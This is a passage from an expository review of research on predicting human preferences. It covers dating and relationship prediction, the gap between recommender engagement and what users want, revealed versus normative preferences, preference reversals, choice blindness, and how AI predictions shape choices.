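This doesn't contradict the 2017 result, because ChatGPT read the conversation after it took place. The outcome it predicted also combined all three effects. Two popular people who like nearly everyone they meet will probably exchange numbers, even if they aren't especially suited to each other.

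Shang, Yan and Liu (2025), in *Love First, Know Later*, tried to make up for the lack of a conversation by simulating one. They had language models play both people on a date and then rate how well it had gone. In one test, they gave the models only information from before the real date and compared them with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

One of Shang and colleagues' measures, the AUC, is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen couple who matched than to one who didn't. Guessing would score 0.50. The simulation scored 0.60 and logistic regression 0.61. On a second measure of accuracy, the simulation scored 0.67 and logistic regression 0.66. These figures show practically no difference, although Shang and colleagues write that their method beats the alternatives. The target was again whether two people matched,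 so even a much higher score would not have shown that the simulation could predict relationship variance.

They also prove that such simulations would lead to the best possible matches as the simulated people became more like the real ones. The proof is useful only if someone can make the simulated people realistic enough, and it assumes that people respond consistently at the critical moments of a relationship. The speed-dating results give some reason to doubt that people are so predictable.

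*Researchers predict romantic attraction using brain signals and AI* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a small Israeli study in which a model used brain signals to predict attraction and rejection in a simulated dating app. The model was moderately to highly accurate, and did better with picky participants. But the signals came from people already using the app, so the model detected their reactions instead of forecasting them. None of these tests predicts relationship variance from information collected before two people encounter each other.

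### How satisfied couples are, and will be

A dating service might fail to predict first impressions and still identify couples who would be happy together for years. To test this directly, researchers would have to collect data from people before they met, then follow those who became couples. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel knew of no study that had done this.

Much more research covers people who are already together. *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 datasets covering 11,196 couples. It used random forests to predict each person's satisfaction at the start of a study and at its end, 14 months later on average, as well as how their satisfaction changed over time. Some models used facts about the individuals, such as age, personality and depression. Others used their judgments of the relationship,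 such as how committed they thought their partner was.

| Information used to predict a woman's satisfaction | Variance explained at the start |
|---|---|
| Facts about her partner | 5% |
| Her partner's judgments of the relationship | 15% |
| Facts about her | 19% |
| Facts about both | 21% |
| Her own judgments of the relationship | 45% |
| Both partners' judgments | 46% |
| Everything | 44% |

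The same figures apply to men. Adding the partner's judgments to a model that already included a person's own judgments improved its predictions by one point, and adding facts about either of them did not improve its predictions.

The researchers did not ask partners to guess each other's satisfaction, so the results don't show that partners know little about each other's happiness. They used each partner's own view of the relationship, and a man can be delighted with his marriage while knowing that his wife isn't. The measure of satisfaction was also a person's own rating, which favored her other answers on the same questionnaire over her partner's.

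The 45 percent figure is also less impressive than it looks, because many of the questions were very similar to the one being predicted. Someone who agrees that "I feel very lucky to have my partner in my life" is probably satisfied. Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, found that a single general factor accounts for most of the variance in 34 common relationship measures, meaning that people who are happy together tend to answer all of these questions favorably.

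Joel and colleagues had tried to allow for this by leaving out measures of trust, intimacy, love and passion. When they removed eight more measures, including appreciation and conflict, the models explained less, but partners' judgments and facts about the individuals still added very little.

Predictions of future satisfaction were much weaker. A person's judgments of the relationship explained up to 18 percent of the variance in satisfaction at the end of the studies, and no combination of measures explained more than 5 percent of the change in satisfaction over time. Researchers can predict later satisfaction reasonably well just by assuming that happy people will stay happy, but this doesn't help identify the couples whose happiness will grow or fade.

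Change is hard to predict partly because it is hard to measure. If two satisfaction scores are equally spread out, each have a reliability of 0.85 and correlate 0.70 with each other, the reliability of the difference between them is

(0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.50

Half the variance in change would then be noise. A perfect predictor could still explain the other half, which is ten times as much as the best models explained, so this much noise would not account for the models' failure.

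Missing information may explain more. Nearly all the relationship measures were people's own ratings, not observations of how couples behaved, and no questionnaire at the start could record a later illness or the birth of a child. Hilpert, Vowels and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation*, did use data from conversations between partners. Emotions during a positive conversation helped to predict which of 101 couples would separate within two years, while emotions during a negative one did not. But only 17 couples separated, so this exploratory result needs confirmation in a larger group. (Predicting that every couple would stay together would have been right 83 percent of the time.)

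### Did people know beforehand?

People may be no better than the models at predicting whom they will like. The models failed even though they used the speed daters' descriptions of their ideal partners. In earlier research that Joel, Eastwick and Finkel review, people who met face to face were hardly more attracted to those who matched their stated ideals. Shared interests also made little difference.

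None of these studies test people's forecasts about particular dates, which may be more accurate than their general descriptions of an ideal partner. Researchers could show speed daters a profile of everyone they were about to meet, ask them to predict their own ratings, and have a model predict the same ratings from the same profiles. They would need to subtract the actor and partner effects, because a forecaster could look accurate just by predicting who is generally popular.

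People already in a relationship know how much chemistry they have with their partner, information that was not available to the speed-dating models before the dates. But their parents and roommates may still predict more accurately than they do how long the relationship will last, as in the study of college romances described earlier.

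## Predicted choices and what a person wants

Ruth is at a party, eating from a bowl of potato chips and wishing that somebody would take it away. Her host has seen her at other parties and correctly predicts that she will finish it. If he concludes that she wants more chips and refills the bowl, he will make her evening worse. Predicting her behavior even more accurately would not prevent this mistake. He might have been right to refill the bowl if it had held salad.

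*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a version of this example to criticize online platforms for treating what people click on and watch as evidence of what they want.

Even a complete record of someone's choices doesn't show what she wants unless we also assume something about how she chooses. An audit of Twitter suggests that the distinction between choices and wants matters in practice, though the measured differences were small. Economists disagree about how to deal with the distinction, and some deny that we need to look beyond a person's choices.

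### Opposite goals, same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone can't solve the host's problem. They assume that the observer can already predict everything a person will do, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing. He then has to divide her behavior into two parts:

behavior = a way of choosing, applied to a goal

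The goal gives every act in every situation a score. The way of choosing, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns those scores into acts. The table shows four explanations of why Ruth keeps eating.

| Score for eating | Score for stopping | Way of choosing | What Ruth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher score | Eats |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower score | Eats |
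| 0 | 0 | Eats, whatever the scores are | Eats |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the higher score, except when chips are within reach | Eats |

The first two explanations give Ruth opposite goals but predict the same behavior. Watching her in other situations can't show which is right, because reversing both the scores and the way of choosing always leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The third explanation is even more flexible, because if her way of choosing ignores her goal, any goal fits anything she does.

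Some ambiguity about goals is harmless. Doubling every score, for example, doesn't change which option is best for Ruth. But someone who accepts the first explanation will bring her more chips, and someone who accepts the fourth will take them away. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show how bad such errors could be. Whatever an assistant does, her behavior is consistent with some goal for which its loss would be at least half the largest loss possible.

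### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the facts, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this standard, the first two explanations are about equally simple, because turning one into the other takes little more than two minus signs.

The simplest explanations are also absurd. Any explanation has to reproduce everything Ruth does, so it can't be much shorter than a description of her behavior. But adding a few lines to that description makes it a complete explanation. One way is to give a score of 1 to whatever she does and say that she always picks the option with the highest score, which means she never makes a mistake. Another is to say that she would do the same things whatever her goal was.

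A sensible explanation of a person's choices must also identify which ones are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of every such bias, so it would probably be longer than the absurd explanations.

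The claim that sensible explanations are longer is less certain than the rest of the argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments for the claim. The result that any goal fits any behavior doesn't depend on program length or on those arguments.

Nobody believes that Ruth tries to get the worst outcome from every decision, but we reject that idea because of what we already assume about people, not because of anything she has done. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. We need such an assumption even to learn what Ruth wants by asking her. Saying "Please take it away" is also behavior, and it is evidence of her wishes only if people usually ask for what they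 want.

The reward models described earlier make the stronger assumption that people choose the better option more often than not and that their errors are random. This works well enough when someone occasionally clicks on the wrong response, but it fails for Ruth because her errors all go in the same direction. A model that makes this assumption will infer that she loves chips.

### A user with two selves

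Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan replace that assumption with a different one. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and what she wants is what the reflective self wants. The user looks at posts one after another:

- While she is interested, each post is worth *v* to her reflective self. It also costs her *W*, the value of what she could be doing instead.
- After each post, the chance that she is still interested is *q*.
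- Once she has lost interest, she would like to leave, but after each post there is a chance *p* that her impulsive self goes on to the next one. The researchers call this the content's "moreishness".

On average, this gives

posts viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

value to her = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts she wanted to see, and the second covers the rest. Suppose *v* is 3 and *W* is 1.

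| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Even more moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can observe how many posts she views but not what they are worth to her. Two of the changes increase the average session from five posts to nine, but one nearly doubles the value to her and the other cuts it by 40 percent. In the last row, a visit would be worth −9, so she stays away. The platform would see a user spend more and more time on the site and then quit for no apparent reason.

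The platform in this model is designed to make its users happy, and harms them only because its operators assume that longer sessions mean happier users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only the feed's moreishness (how much it makes users want more), the feed with the longest sessions has no value to the user.

Moreish content isn't always bad, since a funny video may appeal to both selves. Session length can also mislead even when a person has no impulsive self. For example, someone who wants to fix a tap will spend longer on a series of six videos than on one clear video, but get less out of each minute. Maximizing time on the site works well if little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

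One way to learn more is to ask users how many posts they had wanted to see. If they wanted to see five on average and saw nine, the excess is four, so

p ÷ (1 − p) = 4, which gives p = 0.8

The platform could not have calculated this from session lengths alone. But it shouldn't just minimize the excess, because the excess is zero for people who never visit.

The model shows how time spent and value can diverge, but it doesn't measure how often they do. It also assumes that a person's reflective preferences are the ones that count, though someone who plans her evenings too strictly might be better off acting on impulse more often.

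### Working back from behavior

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that the same difficulty affects most algorithms trained on human behavior. They call a task an inversion problem when its goal involves a mental state, such as a preference, but the data record only behavior. Solving it means inferring the mental state from the behavior.

In one thought experiment, a "smart pantry" restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he has always limited himself to a few small bags. When he finishes them, the pantry orders larger bags, then more of them. It predicts his eating well, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to.

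The researchers compare this with sonar. A submarine's crew can measure how long a sound takes to return, but they also need to know how fast sound travels in water to calculate an object's distance. Collecting more echoes would not replace that knowledge. Similarly, more data on what people eat would improve predictions of what they will eat, but would not show how their eating relates to what they want.

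The problem also affects algorithms trained on experts' judgments. An algorithm trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns to predict what a radiologist will say, including any errors that come from fatigue, but a hospital wants to know what a rested radiologist would say. According to research that Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues cite, radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning.

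They suggest comparing behaviors that take different amounts of thought. If people click on certain articles but rarely finish them, the clicks are probably a poor guide to what they want. They also suggest surveying a small number of users to learn how behavior relates to satisfaction for different kinds of people and content, then applying the results to everyone else. For example, the pantry's makers might learn that 50-year-olds tend to regret eating a lot of Doritos and that teenage athletes mostly don't. These base rates would improve the pantry's guesses about a typical 50-year-old, but they wouldn't show whether this particular owner regrets eating them.

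### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured how closely an algorithm's choices matched what people said they wanted. Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for at least two minutes.

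In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers separately collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it and answered questions about its tone and how it made them feel.

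The comparison with accounts they followed matters because someone might see angry tweets just because she follows angry people. The table shows how the tweets the algorithm selected differed from the most recent ones.

| | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
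| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| User feels angry | +0.27 |
| User feels happy | +0.12 |

Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than recent tweets overall, but liked its political tweets slightly less. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen tweet from the algorithm would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen recent tweet about 52 percent of the time, or 45 percent for political tweets. But Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. The algorithm was therefore clearly better at giving users what they wanted if judged by time spent, but hardly better if judged by their ratings.

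The audit doesn't show that users disliked most of what the algorithm chose. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reuses the audit's data, says more cautiously that the emotional and hostile content was "not necessarily content that users reported preferring".

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Many people seem to want to see their opponents criticized even when they stop to think about it.

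By contrast, an earlier audit of Facebook, which Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe, found that the news feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower, although users said they valued those posts just as much. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences would have removed this bias. So a bias in people's clicks may or may not be just an impulse they would disown.

The Twitter study has some limitations. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one in a survey instead of scrolling past them. The third feed could use only about 20 tweets per person. The researchers also didn't measure how accurately the algorithm predicted engagement, so we don't know what a perfect predictor of engagement would have shown.

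### Choices that count for more

One reply is that we can still learn what people want from their choices if we study the right ones. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. They say the two are more likely to differ when she accepts a default, faces complicated options, has little experience, has been a target of marketing, or must weigh the present against the future.

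Defaults strongly affect whether people save for retirement. At four American companies, between 25 and 43 percent of new employees had joined the savings plan after six months if they had to sign up. When the companies enrolled everyone who didn't opt out, the figure was between 86 and 96 percent. A prediction that every employee will keep the default would therefore be right 57 to 75 percent of the time under the first system and 86 to 96 percent under the second, even though it uses no information about whether any of them wanted to save.

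In lecture slides, Laibson (2010), a co-author of the paper, gives rounded figures for a typical company. About 40 percent of employees join if they have to sign up, 50 percent if they only have to check a box, 70 percent if they must choose yes or no, and 90 percent if enrollment is automatic. He asks which of these is the normative preference.

Timing causes a different problem. Suppose a workout costs Maria 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit the next day, and she gives anything that isn't immediate only half its weight. On Sunday, a workout planned for Monday is worth

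−4 ÷ 2 + 6 ÷ 2 = +1

so she plans to go. On Monday, the effort is immediate, and the same workout is worth

−4 + 6 ÷ 2 = −1

so she stays at home. A model could predict both choices correctly, and its user would still not know whether to remind her about the gym.

Beshears and colleagues describe several sources of better evidence, none of which they consider ideal:

- Choices without a default. An employer can require new employees to say yes or no to the savings plan.
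- Choices made after some experience. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that the early fees are mistakes and not a price they are happy to pay.
- Choices by people with relevant training and no conflict of interest.
- What people say. About 70 percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 percent had stopped for at least a day in the past year while trying to.

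At one company, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of them planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. As the studies of self-prediction showed, people are too optimistic about carrying out their good intentions. But a plan can still be evidence of what someone wants, even if she doesn't carry it out.

This approach makes the predictor's task much harder. It would have to forecast what Maria would choose if she had experience, good information and no default option, although most of her recorded choices were not made under those conditions. To test the predictor, researchers would need to put some people in those conditions and compare their choices with the forecasts. High accuracy on ordinary choices wouldn't be enough, because the predictor might have learned only to predict that people will keep the default.

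### When choice is all there is

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, argue that we should use people's choices as a guide simply "because they are choices", without looking for a goal behind them. A theory of someone's underlying preferences may help predict what she will do, but on this view it gives no further grounds for judging what is good for her.

To apply this idea, they separate the options from the conditions in which a person chooses, such as the time or the default. They then replace ordinary preference with a stricter relation:

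x is unambiguously chosen over y if she never chooses y when x is available

If Ruth never takes olives when there are chips, she unambiguously chooses chips over olives. But if she would have the chips removed when asked at the door, and eats them when they are in front of her, she doesn't unambiguously choose either option over the other. Maria's plan to exercise on Monday conflicts with her choice on the day in the same way. Some people would trust the plan because she made it without temptation, and others would trust the later choice because she didn't feel how much effort the workout would take until then. Bernheim and Rangel say that we can't tell from patterns of choice which is right. An analyst may exclude some choices, such as those made in confusion, but needs a reason to do so.

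Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't apply to this approach, because the approach doesn't try to infer a goal. For the same reason, it gives no answer when a person's choices conflict, which is often when they would most like advice.

On this view, a model that could predict all of Ruth's choices would capture everything that matters about her wants. But it would have to predict them under every relevant condition, including what she would choose in advance and with the bowl in front of her. The recommender systems and choice models discussed earlier were mostly tested on choices made under conditions much like those in their training data. They could score very well without revealing that Ruth's choices conflict.

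### Three criteria for a want

A study could score predictions of what someone wants against her choice, what she says she wants, or whether she later endorses the result.

| Criterion | Main advantage | Main weakness | What a good test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | She has to live with the consequences | It may reflect temptation, habit or a default | Choices under several conditions |
| Stated preference | She can give it when she isn't tempted | She may want to look good, or not know what the option is like | Statements about particular options |
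| Later endorsement | She knows how things turned out | She may justify what she already has | A comparison with people who got the other option |

The last criterion can be hard to interpret. Ruth may be glad afterwards that an assistant booked her a quiet holiday, but she might have been just as glad of a lively one. Bernheim argues more generally that measuring well-being directly poses serious conceptual difficulties.

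The difference between the criteria matters least for simple pleasures. People read jokes to enjoy them, so a person's rating of a joke she has just read comes close to measuring what she wants from it. In the study of museum visitors, a recommender system predicted people's ratings of jokes better than their companions did. This is some of the best evidence that an algorithm can predict what a person wants better than people close to her can, although the want in this case lasts only a few seconds.

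For AI assistants, the follow-up study of PRISM participants comes closest to measuring what people want, because they rated and ranked whole conversations instead of picking one of two responses. But they gave their ratings immediately and tended to prefer flattering responses, which they may like in the moment but not want on reflection. The researchers could have learned more by asking them a few weeks later whether the advice had been good.

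The studies of medical treatment use people's stated preferences about important matters, but the questions were hypothetical, and it is often impossible to ask patients later whether they endorse the choice.

To test later endorsement directly, researchers could ask each person to predict which of two options she will be glad to have had, and have a model make the same prediction. They would then assign her one of the options at random and ask her some weeks later whether she would choose it again. With enough people, the researchers could see whether those who got the option the model predicted were more satisfied than those who got the one they had predicted themselves. None of the studies described so far has done this.

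## Preferences formed in the act of choosing

Ruth seemed to have a preference, even though her host couldn't tell what it was. Many psychologists think that for some questions, people have no preference until they are asked. They think people often form one while answering, so what they prefer depends on how the question is asked. They call this a constructed preference.

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, repeats a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." If people likewise form their preferences only when they choose, a model could predict everything a person will say without discovering anything she wanted beforehand. The evidence that preferences form this way is much stronger for prices and unfamiliar decisions than for simple likes and dislikes.

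### One pair of bets, two rankings

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about pairs of bets like this one:

| | Win | Lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $4 (99% chance) | $1 (1% chance) | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
| Long shot | $16 (33% chance) | $2 (67% chance) | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

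In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone with a settled preference should price the bet they chose higher. But 73 percent of the students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Two more experiments varied the method. In one, people named the most they would pay for each bet. In the other, people played for real money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider.

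| | Selling, imaginary | Buying, imaginary | Selling, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safe bet | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Priced the safe bet higher after choosing the long shot | 6% | 27% | 11% |

One kind of reversal was much more common than the other, which random slips can't explain. The students who reversed had also reported as strong a preference for the safe bet as those who didn't, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

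Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds. In the first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth, while prices for the safe bets averaged 7 cents less. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chance of winning.

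In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of an interview with one student, he chose the safe bet over the long shot three times out of three. He also priced the safe bet at 400 points every time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. A model could easily learn to predict both his choices and the order of his prices. But its designers still couldn't tell from those predictions which bet he prefers, because he chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher.

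Suppose a man prefers a safe bet to a long shot, yet says the long shot is worth 550 points and the safe bet 400. An experimenter can sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for 400. The man has lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 people whose preferences had reversed in this way. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how such trades could lose them points, and two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

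### Attempts to make the reversals disappear

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, 87 percent of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

As Slovic recounts, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments in 1979 "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They tested 13 possible objections, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The preference reversals persisted, and two later studies by other economists found them even with larger stakes.

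Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman investigated the cause of the reversals in 1990 by including a sum of cash among the options. If someone prices a long shot at $6 but would rather have $5 than play it, his price is higher than his choices imply. Overpriced long shots accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. Slovic warns that "overpriced" means only that the price is inconsistent with the choice, not that the choice reveals the true preference.

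The problem also occurs outside gambling. In the same research, 74 percent of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75 percent put a higher price on the later payment. In another study, people compared two highway safety programs, and 67 percent chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the programs with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. A model that perfectly predicted the preferences shown by one method would be badly wrong about those shown by the other.

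### A price from a social security number

The two questions about the bets asked for different things, but Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, changed people's answers to a single question by first showing them an irrelevant number.

In one experiment, researchers showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

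| Average highest price | Lowest fifth of social security numbers | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Although the prices were arbitrary, more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. The threefold differences are rough estimates because each fifth had only 11 students.

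Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single price. Suppose a woman's range is $5 to $30 for the average wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one, and her number ends in 25. She could reasonably accept or refuse either bottle at $25. If she happens to accept the average wine, she will also accept the rare one, and the prices she names afterwards will both be above $25. Her later answers will look as if they came from fixed values, though a different number might have led to different answers.

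To rule out the possibility that the students were just unsure how good the products were, the researchers had 132 people listen to an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds. They then asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, in about the same proportions, and their prices did not converge over nine rounds.

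The starting number changed how much people asked to be paid to hear the noise, but apparently not how much they disliked it. In another version of the experiment, students with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average, while those with low numbers asked for $3.55. Yet when they ranked the noise against ten other nuisances, such as just missing a bus, the two groups found it about equally annoying.

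### Defending a choice one didn't make

People can usually give reasons for their choices, but this doesn't necessarily mean they had a preference before anyone asked. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested how closely people's reasons are tied to their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

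Participants noticed only 13 percent of the switches at the time. Including everything they said afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. Their explanations for switched faces were as confident and detailed as those for faces that had not been switched. Some explanations cited features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been reasons for the original choice. A few instead described the face the person had chosen, mentioning, for example, a smile that was missing from the picture in the participant's hand.

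The researchers called this choice blindness, but people may notice more switches than the name suggests. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) repeated the test on a computer with 64 people while measuring their pupils, which widen when someone is surprised. Pupils widened after switches whether or not the person reported them, and people often admitted later that they had noticed and said nothing. Some comparisons involved very few people (11 in one case), and the test did not use the card trick, which might make a switch harder to spot. Still, the results suggest that the 2005 figures were low partly because people were reluctant to speak up. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues also found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed unreliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, 2025).

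Choice blindness is weak evidence that people had no preference, because someone may prefer one stranger's face for a moment and then forget about it, or be too polite to correct the experimenter. The made-up reasons are more of a problem for designers of AI assistants, because an assistant that learns from a user's explanation of her choice may learn a reason that played no part in it.

### Are preferences discovered?

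Plott, who had failed to get rid of the reversals in 1979, later proposed that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. On this view, participants in the early experiments had not yet learned what they wanted.

The best evidence for him comes from experimental markets. Slovic reports that two teams, one including Grether, eliminated the reversals by having people trade repeatedly, with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people who keep losing money through inconsistent answers have a reason to make them consistent, even if they have discovered nothing about their tastes. The student in the interview could have escaped the trick equally well by lowering his price for the long shot or by choosing it over the safe bet.

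A stronger test is whether people who start from different numbers end up at the same price. Ariely and colleagues tested this with auctions in which groups of six to eight people bid to be paid for hearing the unpleasant noise. Bids became more similar within each group, apparently because the bidders learned from each other what to ask for. But groups that had started from $1 did not move toward those that had started from 10 cents. The average payment was 59 cents in the $1 groups and 8 cents in the 10-cent groups.

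Plott could reply that nine rounds are too few, and that people in the auction got no feedback showing that their price was wrong. Someone who buys wine every week for years gets more useful feedback, because she can notice that she likes the cheaper bottle just as much.

Itamar Simonson, who had earlier written with Tversky about how preferences depend on context, raised a different objection in 2008, arguing that people also have inherent preferences that may not show until they encounter the option. A man who has never eaten a mango can't say whether he likes mangoes, but he may be the kind of person who will love the first one he tastes.

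This view leaves the most room for an algorithm to predict people's preferences better than they can, because there would be a fact about the man's taste that he could not yet know. The recommender in the museum study did something similar when it used four earlier ratings to predict how funny people would find particular jokes. Those ratings should not have helped if people made up their reactions entirely on the spot.

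Simonson's view also fits the noise experiments better than it might seem to, because people who had heard the noise disliked it to a similar degree whatever number they had seen, and only the price they put on it was arbitrary. But *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up by the same researchers, suggests that people don't always know even whether a familiar activity is pleasant.

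### Three cases for a predictor

Whether a model can be right about what someone wants depends on how far her preference is settled.

| | Settled | Settled within limits | None until asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | She prefers the keyboard to the trackball | She would pay between $5 and $30 for the wine | She has never thought about highway safety programs |
| Answers to different wordings | The same | Different, but within the range | Possibly opposite |
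| What a model can get right | Her preference | The range, and her answer to a particular question | Only her answer to a particular question |

In the middle case, an assistant can correctly predict that its user would refuse the wine at $40. It may also correctly predict that she will pay $22, but only because its data include the price she saw first. A shop could use the same model to find the question that would get her to pay $29.

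Slovic thinks that people construct preferences mainly when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as one about a career, a home or surgery. People might also most want a good predictor for these decisions. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor helps create the wishes he is supposed to respect. A treatment-preference predictor has a similar problem, because the survey that supplies its training data may have helped create the answers.

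An ordinary retest can't distinguish the three cases, since the student with the bets would easily have passed a retest of either his choices or the order of his prices. Likewise, the stable part of people's answers in Twin-2K-500 could include stable reactions to how the questions were asked.

Researchers could test whether a person's preference depends on how a question is worded by asking it in several ways. They would have to assign the first wording at random, because people tend to make later answers agree with earlier ones. A model could then predict each person's answer to every wording, including those she didn't see first. If it predicted the same answer every time, and was accurate for each randomly assigned group, an assistant would have a reason to act on the prediction. If the predicted answers differed, the assistant would do better to explain the options and let her decide.

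### When people know about the prediction

Showing people a prediction of what they will choose can change their choice. Suppose a restaurant app shows diners a prediction of whether they will order fish or steak. A contrary diner orders the other dish, so the prediction is always wrong, even if the app could have predicted the order perfectly without showing it. An obliging diner orders whichever dish the app shows, which makes any prediction correct. High accuracy with obliging diners would therefore not mean that the app had identified what they wanted.

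*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) examines a milder case, in which people knew that a prediction existed but not what it was. Most of its four studies, which had 1,305 participants in total, used a game based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The contents are fixed before the player chooses, so taking both boxes always earns a dollar more than taking Box B alone.

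In the larger of the first two studies, 42 to 45 percent of people took only Box B when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15 percent when they believed the contents were random. A third study found a similar effect whether the predictor was an AI or a human expert. It used everyday scenarios, such as whether to accept a second job interview after the first company had predicted whether applicants would look elsewhere. People gave up the extra option 27 percent of the time when an AI had made the prediction, 37 percent when a human expert had, and 11 percent when nobody had.

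Belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't fully explain these choices. Suppose a player treats her own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted, and thinks it is right with probability *q*. She can then expect

3*q* dollars from taking only Box B

1 + 3(1 − *q*) dollars from taking both

Taking only Box B is better if *q*, the AI's accuracy, is above two-thirds. But players estimated it at 62 to 63 percent on average, and those who took one box gave about the same estimates as those who took both.

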